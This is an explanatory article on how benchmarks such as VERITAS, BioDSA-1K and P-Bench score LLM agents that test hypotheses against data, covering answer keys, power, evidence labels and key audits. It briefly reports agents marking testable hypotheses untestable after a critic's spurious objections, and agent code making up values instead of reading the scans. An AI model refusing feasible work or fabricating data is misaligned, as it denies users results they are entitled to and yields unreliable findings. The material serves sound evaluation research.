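# Evaluating LLM agents that test scientific hypotheses against datasets: verdicts, evidence labels and inconclusive outcomes

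## What a hypothesis-testing agent does and what can be scored

A hypothesis-testing agent is a system that uses a large language model (LLM) to test a research hypothesis against a dataset. The user gives it a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "patients with a certain heart disease pump out less of their blood per beat than healthy people", and a table of records or a collection of medical images. The agent plans an analysis, writes and runs code, and returns a verdict of yes, no or inconclusive. A run is one complete attempt by one agent to test one hypothesis.

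Several research groups have built test sets to measure how often such verdicts are right. *BIODSA-1K* (Wang, Danek and Sun, 2025) takes its hypotheses from published biomedical studies. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set drawn from economics, biology and medicine. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) presents both an agent for medical images and 64 hypotheses to test it on. Each set has an answer key, meaning the verdict, label or statistic that the evaluator treats as correct. Scoring a run is harder than checking its final verdict against the key, because the run also contains a plan, measurements, code and statistics, and an agent can make a mistake in any of these and still reach the right verdict.

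### One run from start to finish

Stoffl and colleagues document one VERITAS run in full. It tested the hypothesis "DCM patients show significantly lower LVEF than normal controls." DCM is dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart's main pumping chamber, the left ventricle, stretches and weakens. LVEF is the left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of the blood in that chamber pumped out with each beat. The data were heart scans from a public collection of 150 people, including 30 DCM patients and 30 healthy controls.

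VERITAS splits the work among several LLM instances with different instructions: a principal investigator, an imaging specialist and a statistician. In this run, GPT-5.2 filled most of the roles. The team first had to decide whether the data could answer the question. The imaging specialist checked that the software could outline the left ventricle and counted the people in each group. The team then declared the hypothesis testable. For three other heart hypotheses in the bank, the correct decision is that the data can't test them. One of these concerns systolic blood pressure, and the collection has no blood pressure readings.

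Next came the plan. The principal investigator fixed the quantity to measure and ruled out substitutes for it:

ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after contraction) / volume when full × 100

The statistician chose a Welch t-test, a standard test of whether the averages of two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Welch's version does not assume that the values are equally spread out in both groups. The plan went into a structured file so that an evaluator could later check whether the agent had followed it.

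A separate image model then outlined the left ventricle in the scans of all 60 people at both moments of the heartbeat. Every later number depends on these outlines, but VERITAS does not check their quality during a run. It instructs its imaging specialist to assume they are adequate.

The coding instance wrote a script that turned the outlines into volumes and the volumes into ejection fractions, checked for impossible values such as a heart that is larger after contracting, ran the t-test and saved the results. When a script fails, VERITAS passes the error message back and the agent tries again, up to eight times in a round. The saved results were these:

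| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean ejection fraction, DCM patients | 18.6% (standard deviation 8.2) |
| Mean ejection fraction, controls | 61.2% (standard deviation 5.3) |
| Difference | −42.6 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −46.1 to −39.1 |
| p-value | 7.33 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Effect size (Cohen's d) | −6.15 |

In the last phase, the team discussed the results and gave its verdict. Its instructions allow a yes when the p-value is below 0.05 and the difference is in the direction the hypothesis claims. Both conditions held, and the team answered yes. Separately, the evaluator's software applied a fixed rule to the saved statistics and assigned the evidence label "supported". The agents never see this label.

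### What the statistics mean

A statistical test starts by assuming a null hypothesis, which the researcher usually hopes to reject. Here the null hypothesis is that the average ejection fraction is the same in DCM patients and healthy people. The p-value is the probability of getting a test result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) emphasize those other assumptions in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A tiny p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false, but it may also mean that the analyst broke the study protocol or picked the result because it looked good. Perhaps the most common misreading is that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

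The significance level is the cut-off for the p-value. It is nearly always 0.05, and the researcher has to set it before seeing the data. If the p-value is below the cut-off, the result counts as significant and the researcher rejects the null hypothesis.

A large enough sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant, so the p-value should be reported with an effect size. In the cardiac run, the averages for patients and controls differ by 42.6 percentage points. Cohen's d divides this difference by the typical spread within the groups, about 7 points here, so that effects can be compared across studies that use different units. The run's d is 6.15, far above the 0.8 that conventionally counts as large, and there is almost no overlap between patients and controls.

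The confidence interval gives the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, meaning those that the same test would not reject at the 0.05 level. The 95% describes the method, which over many valid studies would produce intervals that contain the true difference 95% of the time. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that readers who see an interval are less likely than those who see only a p-value to declare flatly that an effect exists or does not, although many still overstate how certain the interval is.

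Power is the probability that a test will come out significant if an effect of a stated size exists, given the sample size. A power figure is meaningless without that effect size. With 30 people in each group, power is 0.48 for an effect of d = 0.5 and 0.86 for an effect of d = 0.8. Given the spread in this run, those effects correspond to differences of about 3.5 and 5.5 points of ejection fraction. If the minimum acceptable power is the customary 0.80, these 60 people are enough to detect the larger difference reliably but not the smaller one.

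Somebody therefore has to specify the smallest effect that would matter, called the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI), which the study should be able to detect. In medicine it can come from patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain marked on a 100 mm line, where a change of 9 mm is the point at which patients feel "slightly better" instead of the same. Often there is no such reference point. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, observes that most psychological theories do not state which effects are too small to matter, and that the number of participants a researcher can afford tends to determine the SESOI.

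In VERITAS, the agents plan with d = 0.5 for every comparison of groups, but the evaluator's rule uses a value set for each hypothesis, here 0.8. The statistician agent therefore flagged the cardiac study as underpowered, while the evaluator counts it as adequately powered. The disagreement had no consequence because the p-value was so small. If the result had not been significant, the agents' instructions would have led them to "inconclusive", while the evaluator's rule would have given "refuted" from the same numbers.

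### Why "not significant" can mean two things

Two hypotheses from the VERITAS bank show the problem. One is that body weight correlates with the position, in the scan sequence, of the frame that shows the heart at its fullest. Stoffl and colleagues included it because there is no physiological reason to expect such a correlation. With 150 people, the analysis has a power of 0.96 to detect a moderate correlation. When the result is not significant, it is fair to conclude that there is probably no correlation worth mentioning.

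The other hypothesis is that brain tumours lacking two particular stretches of chromosome have a smaller share of tissue that lights up under contrast dye. Only 13 patients in the relevant group have such tumours, against 86 who do not. The power to detect a medium-sized difference is 0.38, so a study like this one would miss a real difference of that size about six times in ten. A non-significant result here provides almost no evidence about whether the hypothesis is true, yet a scoring scheme with only "yes" and "no" would credit an agent for answering "no".

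A non-significant result does not prove there is no effect, even when the test has high power. Greenland and colleagues point out that a test can have 90% power against an alternative and return a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, even though the data fit the alternative better than the null hypothesis. The confidence interval is a safer guide because it shows whether effects large enough to matter are still compatible with the data.

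### What can be right or wrong

The agent first decides whether testing the hypothesis is feasible, and it can get this wrong in two ways. It may proceed without a variable it needs, perhaps by substituting another without saying so, or it may decline to test a hypothesis that the data could settle. Stoffl and colleagues saw the second error when they added a "critic" instance to the planning stage. The critic raised spurious objections, and the agent team then marked testable hypotheses as untestable.

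The choice of analysis is harder to judge, because code can run without trouble even when the analysis is wrong, as it did in the following cases. Miao and colleagues describe a task about whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with the purity of the tissue sample. A few extreme values dominate the data. GPT-5.4 noticed them but still ran an ordinary linear regression and reported a highly significant association. A test based on ranks, which extreme values cannot dominate, finds no significant association. In VERITAS, agents made the opposite error on the hypothesis that brain tumours without a mutation in the IDH gene have larger contrast-enhancing areas than tumours with it. A comparison without adjustment gives a p-value of 9.67 × 10⁻²⁹. In four runs the agents adjusted for tumour grade. Tumours without the mutation are mostly of the highest grade, and high-grade tumours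 are the ones that enhance, so the adjustment removed the difference the hypothesis was about. The p-value rose to 0.593 and the verdict was no.

However, marking every departure from the reference analysis (the one behind the answer key) as an error would be too strict. In the cardiac example, the reference analysis was a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares ranks, and the agent's t-test led to the same label. Miao and colleagues trained their own agent without a separate reward for picking the expected method, because several methods may be defensible for one task. They relied on the p-value to identify bad choices.

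The numbers can be wrong even when the plan is sound, most obviously when the code invents data. Stoffl and colleagues also ran VERITAS on smaller open-weight models, and 8.8% of the runs that reached the statistics phase failed there because the code made up values instead of reading them from the scans.

A fixed rule assigns the evidence label without any judgement, but errors from earlier steps carry through to it. In the tumour-grade runs, the rule returned "refuted" because it received a non-significant p-value from a large sample and could not detect that the adjustment was a mistake.

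Finally, the verdict can contradict correct numbers. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) includes cases in which an agent obtained p-values as high as 0.78 and 0.87, apparently read them as strongly significant, and answered with a strong yes. Agents also reach correct verdicts from bad analyses. Guessing succeeds fairly often when there are only two or three possible answers, and Wang and colleagues warn that a correct decision does not guarantee a correct analysis.

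The test sets also use different terms for the outcome. The table matches these terms as closely as their definitions allow, assuming a two-sided test, which looks for differences in either direction.

| What the analysis runs into | VERITAS verdict | VERITAS evidence label | BioDSA-1K | P-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant effect, direction as claimed | yes | supported | True | reject |
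| Significant effect, opposite direction | no | refuted | False | reject |
| No significant effect, enough data | no | refuted | False | fail to reject |
| No significant effect, too little data | inconclusive | underpowered | no clear match | fail to reject |
| Needed variable or group missing | none (the run should stop) | invalid | Non-verifiable | no match |

In P-Bench, "reject" means rejecting the null hypothesis, which usually supports the researcher's idea. "Non-verifiable" and "inconclusive" have different meanings. Wang and colleagues use "non-verifiable" only for datasets that lack relevant variables or tables, for instance when a claim compares the number of mutations in two kinds of metastasis and the data do not record mutation counts. Their scheme has no obvious label for a dataset whose only problem is a small sample. VERITAS uses "invalid" for both untestable hypotheses and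 crashed analyses.

### From checking texts to producing evidence

The three-way answer comes from automated fact-checking. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators use Wikipedia to mark 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or "not enough info", and Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, applied the scheme to 1,409 scientific claims and the abstracts of research papers. Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, list several later datasets with the same three labels, and they distinguish whether a claim is true from whether a given text supports it, which the labels can blur. Fact-checking researchers already knew that scoring a system on labels alone overstates its ability. The best system that Thorne and colleagues built labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also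 had to supply the right sentences as evidence for a "supported" or "refuted" label. In fact-checking, the evidence already exists, so annotators can mark the sentences that justify a label, and a system that finds "p < 0.001" in an abstract only has to understand it. A hypothesis-testing agent has to produce the p-value itself, so an evaluator has no marked sentence to compare it with and must either redo the analysis to get a reference value or judge the agent's statistics by a rule. "Not enough info" also covers two cases here, because a dataset may lack the variable altogether or may have it for too few people, and identifying the second case requires a power calculation.

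## Choosing the hypotheses and building the answer key

To score a hypothesis-testing agent, an evaluator needs a list of hypotheses, a dataset for each, and an answer key. The key can come from the conclusions of published papers, statistics that the evaluator recomputes, simulated data, or attempts to repeat a study with new data. The choice of source also determines whether a "correct" verdict is one that a sound analysis of the dataset would reach or one that is true of the world. A verdict can be correct about the dataset but wrong about the world if an effect appears in the sample by chance.

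### Published conclusions

Published papers are the easiest source of hypotheses. Wang and colleagues built BioDSA-1K from cBioPortal, a public collection of cancer datasets that links each dataset to its paper. They downloaded the abstracts, excluded ambiguous cases in which a paper's analysis went beyond its dataset, and prompted GPT-4o to extract hypotheses that a statistical test could settle from each title and abstract. This produced 1,029 hypotheses and 1,177 analysis plans from 329 papers. The data are realistically messy, with an average of six tables per task and 879 columns per table.

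Published papers mostly report successes. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large study in *Nature*, reports that an estimated 2,747 of the 3,066 outcomes in a subsample of 200 papers, or 89.6%, were statistically significant. A test set copied from the literature would therefore contain very few false hypotheses, and an agent could do well by always answering yes.

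Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write the false hypotheses. The prompt asked for a "random perturbation" of each hypothesis that would make it wrong. Nothing guarantees that the altered statement is wrong, and no test can settle some of the pairs. One published example is "The PIK3R1 gene is frequently mutated in glioblastoma samples", paired with the counter-hypothesis that the gene is not frequently mutated. Neither statement defines "frequently", so an agent that found the gene mutated in 10% of samples could defend either verdict.

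The supporting evidence in the key is even less reliable. The prompt required numerical results and the names of columns that exist in the dataset, but GPT-4o was given only the title and abstract. Many abstracts contain no such numbers, so the instruction encouraged the model to make them up. Wang and colleagues linked each hypothesis to its dataset so that someone could validate the claim later, but they don't describe rerunning the analyses themselves. GPT-4o, which helped write the benchmark, also powers several of the agents they tested on it.

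The published claim may also be false. The best recent evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). SCORE's replication paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), describes attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers by testing them on new data. Teams found a significant effect with the same pattern for 151 claims (55%), no significant effect for 98, and a significant effect with the opposite pattern for 24. Small samples don't explain the failures, because the median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%. Earlier projects had similar results. The New York Times (2026) reports that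 one team matched the original results for only 39% of 100 psychology papers, and that fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments held up when repeated.

SCORE's results do not show that half the keys in BioDSA-1K are false, because SCORE covered the social and behavioural sciences and its teams used new data. An agent on BioDSA-1K gets the same data as the original study. If the original result was due to chance in the sample, the agent will find it too, and the key will be correct for that dataset even though the finding does not hold more widely. If the original analysis was flawed, an agent that spots the flaw and answers no gets no credit.

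### Statistics recomputed from the data

The obvious remedy is to rerun the analysis and take the key from the output. Stoffl and colleagues did this for all the testable hypotheses in the VERITAS bank, which is split evenly between the heart scans and a collection of 501 patients with gliomas, a type of brain tumour. For each hypothesis, they loaded reference outlines of the heart or tumour, calculated the measurements with the same functions the agents have, and ran a fixed test for that type of question: a rank test for a difference between two groups, a rank correlation for a relationship between two quantities, or a survival model for time until death. They saved the statistics, calculated the power at the SESOI for that hypothesis, and applied the rule that produces the evidence label. A domain expert validated the results.

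The hypotheses also fall into six tiers, based on what an agent must do. Five hypotheses are untestable. Nine need only the patient records, for example to test whether taller people weigh more. Another 23 need one measurement from the scans, and six need a quantity the agent must construct, such as the ratio of heart muscle to chamber volume. Sixteen combine scans with patient records. The last five need a model with several variables, for example to test whether a chemical change to the MGMT gene is associated with longer survival after accounting for age and the extent of surgery.

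This kind of answer key contains a p-value, an effect size and a statistical power value, so the evaluator can check an agent's statistics as well as its verdict. Writing one takes a lot of expert work per hypothesis, which is presumably why the bank of hypotheses is small.

Miao and colleagues automated much of that work for P-Bench with a coding agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5. The agent found statistical claims in economics and biology papers and in biostatistics teaching materials, linked each claim to its data and code, and reran each analysis on a clean machine. The answer key came from the logs of these reruns instead of the text of the papers. Miao and colleagues discarded any claim without a rerun that reached the same conclusion. Reviewers trained in statistics then audited every remaining task. P-Bench has 425 tasks, 203 easy and 222 hard, across 17 categories of method.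 No category accounts for more than 19% of the tasks, so an agent can't do well by relying on one test.

The reruns provide stronger assurance for economics than for biology. For economics, the pipeline executed the script that the original authors had deposited. For biology, it wrote new code from the methods section, which leaves room for misreading. Miao and colleagues dropped every claim that failed to reproduce, which made the keys more reliable but also removed the cases where the data contradict the paper. Those cases would show whether an agent follows its own analysis over the literature.

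Both test sets rely on one reference analysis per hypothesis, though another competent analyst might have analyzed the data differently. One P-Bench task is to test whether seriously ill patients in a coma are more or less likely to die in hospital than a reference group. The reference analysis uses 5,732 of the dataset's 9,105 patients, after filtering and handling missing values. An agent could validly fill in the missing values by a standard method and keep more patients, but its p-value would then differ from the key. The reference p-value here is so low (0.0001) that the conclusion would probably stay the same. In another task, on whether PTEN mutations are associated with metastatic colorectal cancer, the reference p-value is 0.0146, and a different choice of covariates could plausibly raise it above 0.05.

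The wording of the hypothesis can prevent some of these disputes. VERITAS contains two hypotheses about IDH mutations and how much of a brain tumour takes up contrast dye. One includes the phrase "after grade adjustment" and the other doesn't mention adjustment. Agents testing the second adjusted for grade anyway and no longer found the effect. A few more words in that hypothesis could have specified whether to adjust.

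### Simulated data

With simulated data, the evaluator decides what is true. Miao and colleagues simulated 8,642 tasks to train their own agent, Fisher-R1, and the same approach would work for a test set. For each of 27 statistical methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a script that generates data suited to that method. The team then varied the background story, the sample size, the wording of the question and the size of the effect, which could be zero, borderline or medium. Each script writes a dataset, runs the appropriate test on it and saves the result as the answer key.

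In one task, each of 200 web requests goes to one of two groups of servers, and the question is whether response times differ between the groups. A few requests take extremely long, so a rank test is appropriate. It gives p = 0.0184, so the correct answer is "reject". A t-test gives p = 0.0712, which leads to the opposite conclusion. The key file records both numbers so the evaluator can see at once which mistake an agent made.

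The key records the result of the test, not the effect that the script put into the data. The difference matters most in tasks with no effect, where about one in twenty datasets will still give a significant result at a cut-off of 0.05, and the key for those is "reject". Miao and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a correct analysis would give the same answer and an agent can't know that its significant result arose by chance. This key is reasonable for training and for grading a single analysis, but to measure how often an agent reports effects that don't exist, the evaluator needs to know the true effect. Of the four sources, only simulation can supply both the test result and the true effect.

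Generating the data from templates also keeps a model from remembering the answer, since there is no paper to remember. But the data are less realistic, because each template is designed around one method and its data fit that method better than real data would. The templates were checked for syntax errors and consistent naming, but if one contains a statistical mistake, that mistake will be in roughly 320 tasks. Still, training on these tasks did make Fisher-R1 better at P-Bench's real datasets, so they must capture something that matters in practice.

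### Replication outcomes

The fourth option is to take the answer key from people who repeated the study. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) used 39 papers from SCORE. For each paper, a human team had preregistered a plan, obtained new data, run the analysis and reported whether the result met the criteria for success. The usual criterion is a significant effect at the 0.05 level with the same pattern as the original. It was met for 20 papers and not for the other 19.

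That near-even split is the main advantage. CORE-Bench, an earlier test set of 90 papers, includes only results that reproduce, so an agent that approved every result would appear to make no mistakes. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) gives the same reason for including failures, which is that an agent must recognise when a result does not hold. The human reports also document each stage of the work, so Nguyen and colleagues could define 3,128 points at which to check an agent's progress.

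Nguyen and colleagues kept only studies with a single quantitative check, a clear pass or fail, and complete materials, which left only 39. With so few studies, changing the answer key for one moves the score by 2.6 percentage points.

Whether a claim counts as "replicated" also depends on how success is judged, which a two-way key does not show. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* compares 13 ways of judging success on the same replications. The share of papers that succeed ranges from 28.6%, if the original effect has to lie within the new study's confidence interval, to 74.8%, if the judgement rests on the old and new data combined. An evaluator who uses these outcomes has to adopt the criterion behind them too, and should tell the agent what it is. A failed replication also does not prove that the original claim was false, because the new study may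 have missed a real effect or differed from the original in a way that mattered.

### The mix of hypotheses

The test set needs control hypotheses, whose correct outcomes are known by design, whatever the source of the answer key. VERITAS has five types of control. The last column of the table counts the answer keys that Stoffl and colleagues give for the individual hypotheses.

| Control type | Number | Example | Answer keys |
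|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | DCM patients have a lower ejection fraction than healthy people | 33 supported, 4 refuted |
| Reversed direction | 12 | DCM patients have a higher ejection fraction than healthy people | 12 refuted |
| No effect | 4 | The number of frames in a heart scan correlates with body weight | 4 refuted |
| Underpowered | 6 | Among 30 healthy people, weight correlates with ejection fraction | 5 underpowered, 1 supported |
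| Untestable | 5 | Patients with thickened heart muscle have a larger left atrium (the outlines omit the atrium) | 5 invalid |

Positive controls test whether an agent can find a real effect. Reversed controls use the same data and produce the same tiny p-value, so they catch an agent that accepts a claim because p < 0.001 without checking which group is higher. One of the 12 is really a no-effect control, because it claims that age correlates with tumour volume and the designers expected no relationship. No-effect controls catch an agent that reports an effect in any dataset, and underpowered controls catch one that treats a small, non-significant study as proof that there is no effect. Untestable controls check whether the agent recognises that a variable it needs is missing.

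Four no-effect controls are too few to estimate a false positive rate, and in real data the designer can't be sure that the effect is exactly zero. One of the four is the hypothesis that men with glioblastoma, the most aggressive type of glioma, are older than women with it, and another is that the men live longer. Stoffl and colleagues call these nonsense controls because they see no biological basis for them. The data happened to agree with that view, but a real difference between the sexes would not have been very surprising.

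To build underpowered controls, the designer has to choose an effect size for the power calculation, and published effects are often too large. In the SCORE replications, the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with 80% power takes about 120 people, while detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about 780. A designer who relies on published effect sizes will therefore classify many datasets as large enough when they aren't. Some shrinkage was expected because SCORE selected only positive results, but most designers would pick their hypotheses the same way.

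The mix of verdicts in the answer key should hold within each level of difficulty as well as overall. All five hypotheses in the hardest VERITAS tier are positive controls with the key "supported", so an agent that always answers "supported" gets every one right. Among the simpler single-model agents that Stoffl and colleagues tested, which ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-OSS-20B, some reached up to 92% correct verdicts on this tier without a single correct evidence label. Adding a reversed version of each hypothesis would have taken almost no work.

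### When the designer's intention and the key disagree

The answer key records the result found in the data, which can differ from the result the designer expected, recorded as the control type. In VERITAS, the two differ for five hypotheses. Four of these are positive controls with the key "refuted". For example, the designers expected glioblastoma patients with more than 10 mL of contrast-enhancing tumour to die sooner, but the analysis of 395 patients did not support this, despite a power above 0.99. The expectation may well be right for patients in general but fail in this dataset. Stoffl and colleagues acknowledge that their keys may reflect the dataset rather than the population.

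The fifth case is glioma_14, the hypothesis that patients whose grade 4 tumours carry an IDH mutation survive longer. Only 28 of the 395 patients have the mutation, and the power is 0.72, so the designers put it among the underpowered controls. Its answer key is still "supported" because the result is significant, and under the VERITAS rule, power matters only when a result is not significant. An evaluator who scored this item by its control type would expect "inconclusive" and mark a correct "supported" verdict as wrong.

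Some discrepancies do look like errors. Stoffl and colleagues give 32 as the number of "supported" keys when they discuss the effect of the SESOI, but their table of individual hypotheses has 34. The key for glioma_20, that grade 4 tumours have a larger share of dead tissue than grade 2 tumours, is "supported" in that table and "refuted" in the description of the hypothesis bank. If glioma_20 were refuted and glioma_14 underpowered, the total would be 32, though Stoffl and colleagues do not say whether this is the explanation. On glioma_20, both the GPT-5.2 team and the team of smaller open-weight models answered no in most of their runs, and their statistics gave "refuted". They lost credit that they would have earned if the key had been "refuted". Since both teams reached the same result from the data, the "refuted" version is more likely to be correct.

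An "untestable" label can also be wrong or become outdated. One VERITAS hypothesis is that tumours with an IDH mutation occur more often in the frontal lobe. The answer key labels it "invalid" because the dataset has no field for location. But the agents can load a three-dimensional outline of each tumour, and a capable agent might use it to estimate the tumour's location. The designer has to decide in advance whether to count that as a clever solution or an unauthorised substitute.

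### What the model may already know

A model trained on medical texts can answer many of these questions without opening the dataset. VERITAS's positive controls are mostly textbook findings, and the reversed controls are no harder for a model trained on those findings. BioDSA-1K takes its hypotheses from public abstracts. The three sample tasks that Miao and colleagues print from P-Bench are based on papers from 1995, 2022 and 2023, all of which could have been in the tested models' training data.

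Miao and colleagues did test for memorisation, but only of their own simulated training tasks. They compared the wording of those tasks with that of the P-Bench tasks and found no near-duplicates, which shows that Fisher-R1 did not learn the answers from the simulated tasks. GPT-5.4, or the Qwen model on which Fisher-R1 is built, could still have seen the source papers. P-Bench's stricter score gives some protection, because it requires a p-value close to the key, and a model is more likely to remember that a treatment worked than that p was 0.0146. Some P-Bench datasets also contain added errors and outliers, which can move the p-value away from the published one.

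Items where the dataset contradicts the textbook answer are the best for telling whether an agent analyzed the data or relied on memory. VERITAS happens to have four, which are the positive controls with the key "refuted". The GPT-5.2 team's majority verdict was not "yes" for any of them, which suggests that it was using the data. ReplicatorBench deliberately includes 19, because a model that remembers the original paper will be misled whenever the replication failed. This advantage will fade, though, because SCORE published its results in April 2026 and later models may remember them too.

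### Auditing a key before use

Most of these problems are cheap to find before the first run and awkward to explain afterwards. A reasonable audit goes as follows.

1. Recompute every key from the exact files that the agent will receive, and keep the script and its log. If the result contradicts the source paper, find out why before deciding whether to keep the item.
2. Read each hypothesis for words that no test can settle, such as "frequently", and add whatever is missing: the groups, the measure, the direction, any adjustment.
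3. Run at least one other defensible analysis, for example a t-test beside a rank test, or filled-in values beside deleted rows. If the label changes, accept both answers or drop the item.
4. Tabulate the control types against the keys and examine every mismatch by hand. Check that each key is the same wherever it appears.
5. Have someone who did not write the untestable items try to test them with the agent's tools.
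6. Work out the score of an agent that always gives the same answer, for the whole set and for each level of difficulty. If it is high, add reversed and no-effect items.
7. Ask the model for its verdicts without the dataset. Report results separately for the hypotheses it gets right this way.
8. Fix the key and give it a version number before scoring anything. If an agent's work later exposes an error, correct the key and rescore every agent, including those that had benefited from the mistake.

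## Deriving an evidence label from the statistics

In VERITAS, Stoffl and colleagues use the same fixed rule to make the answer key from the reference statistics and to assign each run's evidence label from that run's statistics. If the rule misclassifies a result, the key and the run's label will usually be wrong in the same way and still match. The scores therefore don't reveal a bad rule, so the evaluator has to check the rule separately.

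### The VERITAS rule

The rule has three steps.

1. If the agents declared the hypothesis untestable, or the analysis crashed, the label is "invalid". The software also checks, for example, that the p-value lies between 0 and 1 and that the effect size lies inside its own confidence interval. A failed check triggers a warning or an "invalid" label.
2. If the p-value is below 0.05, the label depends on the direction of the effect. It is "supported" if the direction matches the hypothesis and "refuted" if it is the opposite.
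3. If the p-value is 0.05 or higher, the software calculates the power to detect the SESOI with the sample sizes the run actually used. The label is "refuted" if the power is at least 0.80 and "underpowered" if it is lower.

For a comparison of two groups, the power calculation starts from this quantity:

λ = d₀ × √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂))

Here d₀ is the SESOI in units of Cohen's d, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The noncentrality parameter λ is roughly the t-statistic the study would produce on average if the true difference were d₀. A t-statistic is significant when its absolute value exceeds about 2, and in repeated studies it would vary around λ with a standard deviation of about 1. Power is therefore about 0.50 when λ is 2 and reaches 0.80 when λ is about 2.8.

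The hypothesis about brain tumours that lack two stretches of chromosome, for example, compares 13 patients with 86. With d₀ = 0.5, λ is 0.5 × √(13 × 86 / 99) = 1.68 and the power is 0.38, so a non-significant result gets the label "underpowered". The size of the smaller group limits the power, which would only reach 0.44 even with an unlimited number of patients in the larger group.

With 30 patients in each group, as in the cardiac run, λ is 1.94 at d₀ = 0.5 (power 0.48) and 3.10 at d₀ = 0.8 (power 0.86). The same non-significant result is therefore labelled "underpowered" if the SESOI is 0.5 and "refuted" if it is 0.8.

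The evaluator and the agents use different values for the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI), which affected the scoring of the hypothesis that patients with thickened heart muscle have a smaller left ventricle, when full, than healthy people. The correct answer is listed as "refuted" because the evaluator uses 0.8. The majority verdict of both VERITAS teams was "inconclusive", almost certainly because the agents plan with 0.5. That verdict counts as wrong, but it would have been right if the evaluator had also used 0.5.

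The label can also change when a run drops patients from the analysis. At d₀ = 0.8, power is 0.81 with 26 patients per group and 0.79 with 25. If a script drops five patients from each group of 30, a non-significant result therefore changes from "refuted" to "underpowered".

### Correlations and survival data

Other kinds of analysis need their own version of λ:

Correlation: λ = arctanh(r₀) × √(n − 3)

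Survival: λ = ln(HR₀) × √(D × p₁ × p₂)

In the first formula, r₀ is the smallest correlation of interest and n is the number of people. In the second, HR₀ is the smallest hazard ratio (the ratio of the two groups' death rates) of interest, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients in each group. D is the number of deaths, so a large study with few deaths can have little power. In both cases the software compares λ with 1.96 on a normal curve. For regressions it uses an F-test.

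The published power values for survival hypotheses do not seem to come from the survival formula. For the hypothesis about IDH mutations and survival in grade 4 tumours, the published power of 0.72 matches the two-group formula with groups of 28 and 367 patients and d₀ = 0.5. The survival formula, with 228 deaths and a hazard ratio of 1.5, gives about 0.35. The key is "supported" with either power value.

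The discrepancy could matter more for the hypothesis that patients with over 10 mL of contrast-enhancing tumour die sooner. Its key is "refuted", with a stated power above 0.99. But with 228 deaths and a hazard ratio of 1.5, the survival formula gives a power of at most 0.86, reached when exactly half the patients are above 10 mL. If fewer than about 30% of patients are on one side of that threshold, the power falls below 0.80 and the key should be "underpowered". That was the most common label among the GPT-5.2 team's runs, and it counted as an error.

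### Why the observed effect must stay out of the power calculation

Many statistics packages offer a different figure, observed power. It uses the same formulas but replaces the SESOI with the effect that the study happened to find. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this figure adds nothing to the p-value. For a one-sided test on a normal curve:

observed power = 1 − Φ(z_α − z_p)

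Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, z_α is the cut-off for significance and z_p is the study's test statistic. Since z_p also determines the p-value, each p-value corresponds to exactly one value of observed power. A result at the cut-off has an observed power of 0.50, and less significant results have lower observed power.

If VERITAS used observed power in step 3, the power of an ordinary non-significant result could never reach 0.80, so every such result would be "underpowered", even with a million patients. Power at a preset SESOI avoids this problem because it depends on the sample size and on an effect chosen without looking at the result.

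VERITAS computes power after the analysis, which is legitimate because the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) was already in the hypothesis file. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) makes a similar point, citing a warning by Giner-Sorolla and colleagues against applying the criticism of observed power to every power analysis done after data collection.

Stoffl and colleagues cite Hoenig and Heisey's paper as a reason for keeping their two power calculations separate. However, step 3 treats power at a preset effect as evidence that an effect is absent, and Hoenig and Heisey reject that too. In one of their examples, the estimated mean is 2 with a standard error of 1.0255. This is just short of significance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The power to detect a true mean of 4 is about 0.97, so someone reasoning from power would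 rule out a mean of 4. But 4 is inside the interval, so the data are compatible with it.

It is a mistake to treat a property of the study design, such as statistical power, as a property of the result. *A power fallacy* (Wagenmakers, Verhagen and colleagues, 2015) argues that a high-power experiment can produce a completely uninformative result and a low-power experiment a highly informative one.

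### Choosing the SESOI

VERITAS has three SESOI profiles, and each hypothesis in the bank carries one of them.

| Type of analysis | Strict | Standard | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups (Cohen's d) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Correlation (r) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Survival (hazard ratio) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The values for group differences are Cohen's conventional ones for small, medium and large effects. They are not specific to heart disease or brain tumours, and Stoffl and colleagues acknowledge that some applications may need their own values.

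Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes better sources for the smallest effect that matters. One is the smallest difference that people can perceive. A study of 22 women tested the theory that women's faces redden during the fertile phase of the cycle as a signal to men. The redness increased, but by too little for men to see, so the theory failed even though the effect was real. Another source is patients' own reports, as in the back pain example. Researchers used such reports to set the smallest important change on a common depression questionnaire at a 17.5% reduction from the starting score.

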